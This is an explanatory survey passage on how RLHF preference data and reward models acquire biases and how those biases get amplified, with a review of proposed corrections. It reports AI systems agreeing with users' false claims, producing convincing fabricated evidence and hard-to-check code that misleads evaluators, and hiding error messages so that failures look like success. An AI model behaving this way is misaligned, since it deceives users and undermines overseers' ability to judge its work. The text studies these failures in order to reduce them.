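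*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses so that they exaggerated one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses per feature, and the majority's choice was compared with the choices of reward models and language-model judges. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the disagreement rate was lowest for lists, at about 15%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Their preference for lists therefore seems mostly to reflect what people like, unlike their preference for jargon.

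The rewriting was imperfect because a padded sentence can also be clumsy, and people may have disliked the clumsiness. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response had jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time, equivalent to a score lead of 0.18 points. A reward model that learned exactly this lead would score the version with jargon higher in every otherwise identical pair. How often one version scores higher therefore can't show whether the model has exaggerated a slight preference or just applied it consistently, but the size of the lead would.

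**Checking whether the user was right.** A preference for agreement is a problem only when the user is mistaken. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each response endorsed them. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable response won than lost.

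| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Annotators had only a weak general preference for agreement, and in two of the datasets it was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. LMArena voters, by contrast, preferred validation most clearly when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, perhaps because they were judging replies to their own messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even labels that reward agreement for good reasons could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. As with the cows on grass, developers need enough exceptions, in this case pairs where the annotator chose a response that corrected a user who was wrong.

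## Optimising against a learned reward, and attempts to correct it

A reward model that has learned to give higher scores to long or agreeable answers is still only predicting annotators' choices. This bias can do more harm in the last stage of RLHF, when developers train a language model to score highly. Even before that stage, a mild bias in the preference data can become stronger in the reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which the longer response won 56% to 63% of comparisons across open preference datasets. The scores of reward models trained on such data became strongly linked to length.

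### How a slight preference grows

In the last stage, developers maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the earlier model, π_ref. For each prompt x, the best possible result is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this result π*. For any model π, the quantity that developers maximise equals

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*),

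and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If raters prefer agreement with the user to correction 62% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of about 0.5. If the model agreed with users' false claims 20% of the time before this stage, its rate of agreement afterwards depends on β as follows.

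| β | Odds of agreeing multiply by | Share of false claims the model agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

The reward model in this example imitates the raters perfectly, so more labels of the same kind would change nothing. At β = 1, a language model that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 62% of the time, the same rate as the raters. At β = 0.25, it would end up agreeing 88% of the time.

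The example gives every agreeing response the same score, but real scores vary. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. Optimisation changes the probability of agreement by

Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is taken over the earlier model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

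When β is large, comparing average rewards is enough. When β is small, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 0.2, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and 1% score 3. The average agreeing response scores only 0.03, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect sycophancy to fall. At β = 1, the model's rate of agreement does fall slightly, from 20% to 19.6%. At β = 0.5, it rises from 20% to 46%, because the rare high-scoring responses now carry about 400 times their original weight.

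The size of the change also depends on how unsure the earlier model was. With the gap of 0.5 and β = 0.25, a model that agreed with only 1% of false claims would end up agreeing with 7%. That is still a sevenfold increase, but it affects far fewer answers.

### Where the gap comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the average reward gap to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices, the gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because firm rejection of one badly wrong answer can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. For example, if the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, it wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09.

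The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Such a rater holds the user's misconception herself, so she may choose the answer that repeats it. They did not test this, but it fits the preferences of LMArena's voters, who favoured validation most clearly when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the responses with publicly available reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

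They then used *best-of-N* selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement scored higher than correction and decreased on the others. Correction scored higher on most of these prompts, so optimising against a learned reward can also make a model more truthful.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had put too much weight on short-term preference signals. As in the conjecture, users were rating replies to their own messages, but one incident can't confirm the conjecture.

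### Better at convincing people than at being right

Sycophancy is easy to recognise once someone checks the user's claim, but training could create a harder problem by teaching a model to make its own mistakes look correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with about 150 hours of human evaluation.

In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests. The researchers had reliable answers for both tasks, so they could measure the evaluators' mistakes.

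The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on LMArena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

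| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, LMArena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

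The last column covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. After the model was trained on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators did worse than chance.

The trained question-answering models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but had an obvious error.

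Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so they were not putting in less effort. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

This last comparison suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, but later work casts doubt on how the researchers trained their models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and argue that major bugs made the setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They report that when they corrected the problems in one experiment, the model stopped exploiting the reward and its accuracy rose to more than 70%.

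Chandna and colleagues had also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, which makes it harder to tell how much the bugs mattered. But their main point is plausible. If a faulty setup prevents a model from becoming more accurate, the model can increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive. They acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive, since they repeated only one of the experiments.

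The human evaluations still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it has been trained on a flawed approximation of their judgement. It is unclear how often this happens in a well-run training process.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Wen and colleagues' evaluators lacked time, but raters can also lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a human sees only the log. The agent can use a command that hides error messages, so the human has to guess whether an empty log means success.

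Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points to the user and a failed one −5. Someone who sees an empty log believes there is a 20% chance that it hides an error, and so gives it

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 points.

An agent that fails gets −5 if it shows the error and 7 if it hides it. Training on these scores rewards concealment, even if every rater is honest and careful. An agent that succeeds but leaves an empty log also gets 7 instead of 10, so it could score higher by adding output that proves its success, whether or not the user needs it.

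*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting a rater's feedback according to what she believes she saw. In its example, people were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched a video and sometimes gave good marks when the hand was between the camera and the ball but not holding it. If the developers know that a rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they can conclude that she values grasping, and reward that instead.

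Their method describes each outcome by a list of features and assumes that a person's score is the sum of the features' values. In the robot example, the features could be "grasping the ball" and "in front of the ball". The rater thinks she sees the first and gives a score of 1, so grasping is worth 1 to her. The hand was really in front of the ball, and the developers can't tell from her score what that feature is worth to her. If she also sees the hand from the side, recognises where it is and gives a score of 0, they can work out both values.

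Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs about what she is shown vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The same approach could in principle apply to a rater who sees everything but lacks the expertise to judge it, such as someone marking a difficult proof.

So far this is only theory. It requires developers to have a list of the features people think about and what they believe in each case, which nobody has. The researchers suggest that an adapted language model could supply an approximate list, but they have not built one. Where possible, a simpler remedy is to show raters more information, such as the earlier comment that the toxicity raters had not seen.

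### Training on ties

Several newer methods try to correct the reward without first correcting the raters. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) adds *ties* to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, such as two equally accurate answers of which only one praises the user. The researchers pick the "winner" at random. Because answers with praise win half of these pairs, training penalises the model for scoring them either higher or lower than plain answers.

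Suppose the reward depends only on how agreeable a response is. If developers mix the comparisons in which agreement wins 62% of the time with an equal number of ties, agreement wins 56% of the time overall, and the reward gap falls from about 0.5 to 0.24. With β = 0.25, the model from the earlier example would then agree with 40% of false claims instead of 65%. Ties can shrink the gap further when the reward can also use features that matter, because those features still predict the ordinary labels.

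Moya and colleagues analyse *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common alternative that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In a simplified linear version, they prove that a model will generally rely on a spurious feature if that feature predicts the winner or is correlated with a feature that matters. More comparisons from the same source do not remove this reliance. In one case, ties reduce it to at most

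αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its former size, where α is the share of ordinary comparisons, and λ₀ and σ² measure how much the spurious feature varies within ordinary pairs and within ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ₀, at most 37.5% of the reliance remains. Ties therefore work best when their two responses differ greatly in the spurious feature.

The researchers also trained a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age and lobby size were only correlated with quality in the training data.

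| Training data | Same pattern as in training | Irrelevant features no longer predict quality | Irrelevant features point the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary comparisons and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on familiar examples did not fall, but the researchers could build good ties only because they had decided what made one hotel better than another. They describe making ties on a large scale as an open problem.

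*Selective Tie Learning* examines which ties to use when there are too many to train on. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, and some ties increase reliance on the spurious feature. The method that needs the least compute is to score every tie with the trained model and keep those with the largest gap between the two responses' scores. With 500 ties chosen this way, a small Llama model reached 92.1% accuracy on hotels whose irrelevant features were misleading, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second test, where the safe response was always right but the number of emojis was misleading, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties.

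Tie training still requires someone to judge that two responses are equally good. In a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about Moya and colleagues' paper, a co-author accepts that ties cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available. Ties chosen by careful experts can help when only hurried raters make a mistake, but not when the experts make it too, because they will not recognise it when they build the ties.

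### Reweighting the comparisons

Developers can also change how much weight each existing comparison gets in training. Wang and colleagues measured a reward model's *susceptibility* to each comparison, meaning how much its test performance would change if that comparison had slightly more weight. To do this, they sampled many small variations of the trained model. If the variations that fit a comparison better also did better on the test, giving that comparison more weight should improve the test result.

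Their test was RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in several styles. The right answer is longer or has more formatting than the wrong one on "easy" items, and the reverse is true on "hard" items. The researchers calculated weights for the training pairs that should make the model worse on easy items and better on hard ones, so that it would rely less on style. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs received negative weights, and they swapped the winner and loser in those. They then trained a new reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, on the reweighted data.

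| Test | Original reward model | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, matching styles | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

Some of the loss on easy items is intended, because a model that ignores style no longer gets help from it. On chat questions, accuracy fell from 91% to about 66% on easy items and rose from 30% to about 66% on hard ones. Accuracy on programming questions barely changed, and the model still did far better on easy items than on hard ones.

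The method also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy version of RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The right response to these prompts is longer than a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the losing response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. A second set of weights, which treated each subject separately, improved overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

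Reweighting by length alone did much worse, so the weights did more than penalise length. The same weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma models. But RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The results therefore show that the method can change the scores it targets, but they are weaker evidence about other tests. Wang and colleagues also did not train a chatbot with the new reward models.

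### Separating quality from style inside the model

Reweighting needs a benchmark that exposes the bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model, CausalRM, intended to separate spurious features automatically. CausalRM divides its internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the score from only one. A second predictor learns to predict annotators' preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation so that this predictor fails. The first part should then hold what determines quality, and the second should hold features like length and flattery.

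Yang and colleagues report better reward models and chatbots, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. However, the labels alone give no reason for length to end up in the second part, which the method ignores. If annotators often choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, and the method is designed to remove whatever predicts those choices from the second part. Limiting how much information the first part can hold may help keep length out of it, but could equally keep out a subtle sign of quality.

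### Removing one bias at a time

Developers who know which bias they want to remove can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. In the example with a gap of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5 points, and the model still agrees with 20% of false claims. When agreement already earns no more reward than correction, the penalty is zero.

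Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the original, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the normal RLHF result. But training needs a detector that recognises agreement with a false claim, even when the agreement is only implied. Developers would be optimising against that detector too, so the model could learn to flatter people in ways the detector misses. They did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

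Penalising one feature can also strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. They trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The penalties shortened its answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change.

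One possible reason is that expressing doubt makes an answer longer. With the smaller penalty, adding a ten-token phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowers the score by 0.4 points. Recent reward models already score confident answers higher, so the penalty would have added to that bias.

The usual tests would not reveal this, because developers normally check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, and the trained chatbot will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed set can show whether a bias has gone, or has instead moved or been overcorrected, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. To find out, developers have to optimise a model against the corrected reward, then measure its accuracy and how other features have changed.

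Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem. Some may have done so, but the published tests are not enough to tell. They recommend testing each method on at least two starting models and reporting length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

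### Rewards built from written criteria

*From Constitutions to Control* tries to make the whole reward visible instead of correcting one feature of a hidden reward. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates certainty or gives needlessly harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

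Developers first fit the weights to a model's rankings of responses, much as they would fit an ordinary reward model to preference labels. They can then inspect and change the weights. They can also add *sign constraints*, which fix whether a criterion counts for or against a response and leave only the size of its weight to be fitted. A criterion for sycophancy, for example, can lower the reward or have no effect, but cannot raise it.

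To test for sycophancy, the researchers asked models to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy greatly reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models they trained. The gap shrank for poems and maths solutions, and also for arguments, a kind of text that was not in the training data. Some of the gap remained, partly because the scoring was imprecise.

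A second experiment tested whether criteria can block an uncorrected bias in the labels. The researchers changed preference labels so that they increasingly favoured recommending jobs along gender lines. Models trained with ordinary reward models copied the bias, and it spread to film recommendations. Models trained with the criteria changed little, with or without sign constraints. One criterion measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but none measured whom the difference favoured, so the reward could not directly learn a preference for stereotypes.

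A reward that cannot learn an unwanted preference from the labels also cannot learn a legitimate one that the criteria leave out. The scoring also takes many judgements per response, and any behaviour missing from the list can become the next one that optimisation exploits. The experiments tested that risk only weakly, because the model was trained to copy the best response from a fixed set and so had little chance to discover new ways of raising its score.

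### Whether principles and model judges avoid the problem

Leading developers keep most details of their training data private, so it is hard to tell how much they still rely on human preference labels in 2026. Wang and colleagues describe RLHF as a dominant method for aligning language models, and say that companies usually address biases by collecting more comparisons and having people and models filter them. One recent project they cite selected 26 million comparisons from 40 million. Tests and proof checkers can replace preferences for tasks such as programming and mathematics, but not for tone, tact or the balance between helpfulness and caution. Even where tests are available, they can be incomplete.

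For these qualities, written principles have an advantage because they can specify that accuracy counts and length does not, which a preference label cannot do. Shapira and colleagues think their results support using feedback from explicit rules or models, because such feedback need not inherit raters' biases.

But a language model has to apply the principles, and it may have biases of its own. When different models applied the same principles in *From Constitutions to Control*, Gemma's rankings led to a reward for sycophancy, Qwen's to almost no reward, and GPT-OSS's to a penalty. The paper could detect and correct Gemma's preference only because sycophancy was one of the criteria.

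Using a single model as the judge also removes some of the variety among human raters. If a few annotators like flattery and others dislike it, their choices partly cancel out, whereas a model judge biased towards flattery will apply that bias to millions of comparisons. However, a model judge is easier to test than a changing group of annotators, because developers can give it a thousand slight variations of the same question, and it is easier to replace if it fails.

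The amplification formula does not depend on who or what produced the reward. A model judge that scores agreement 0.5 points higher has the same effect as the human raters in the example.
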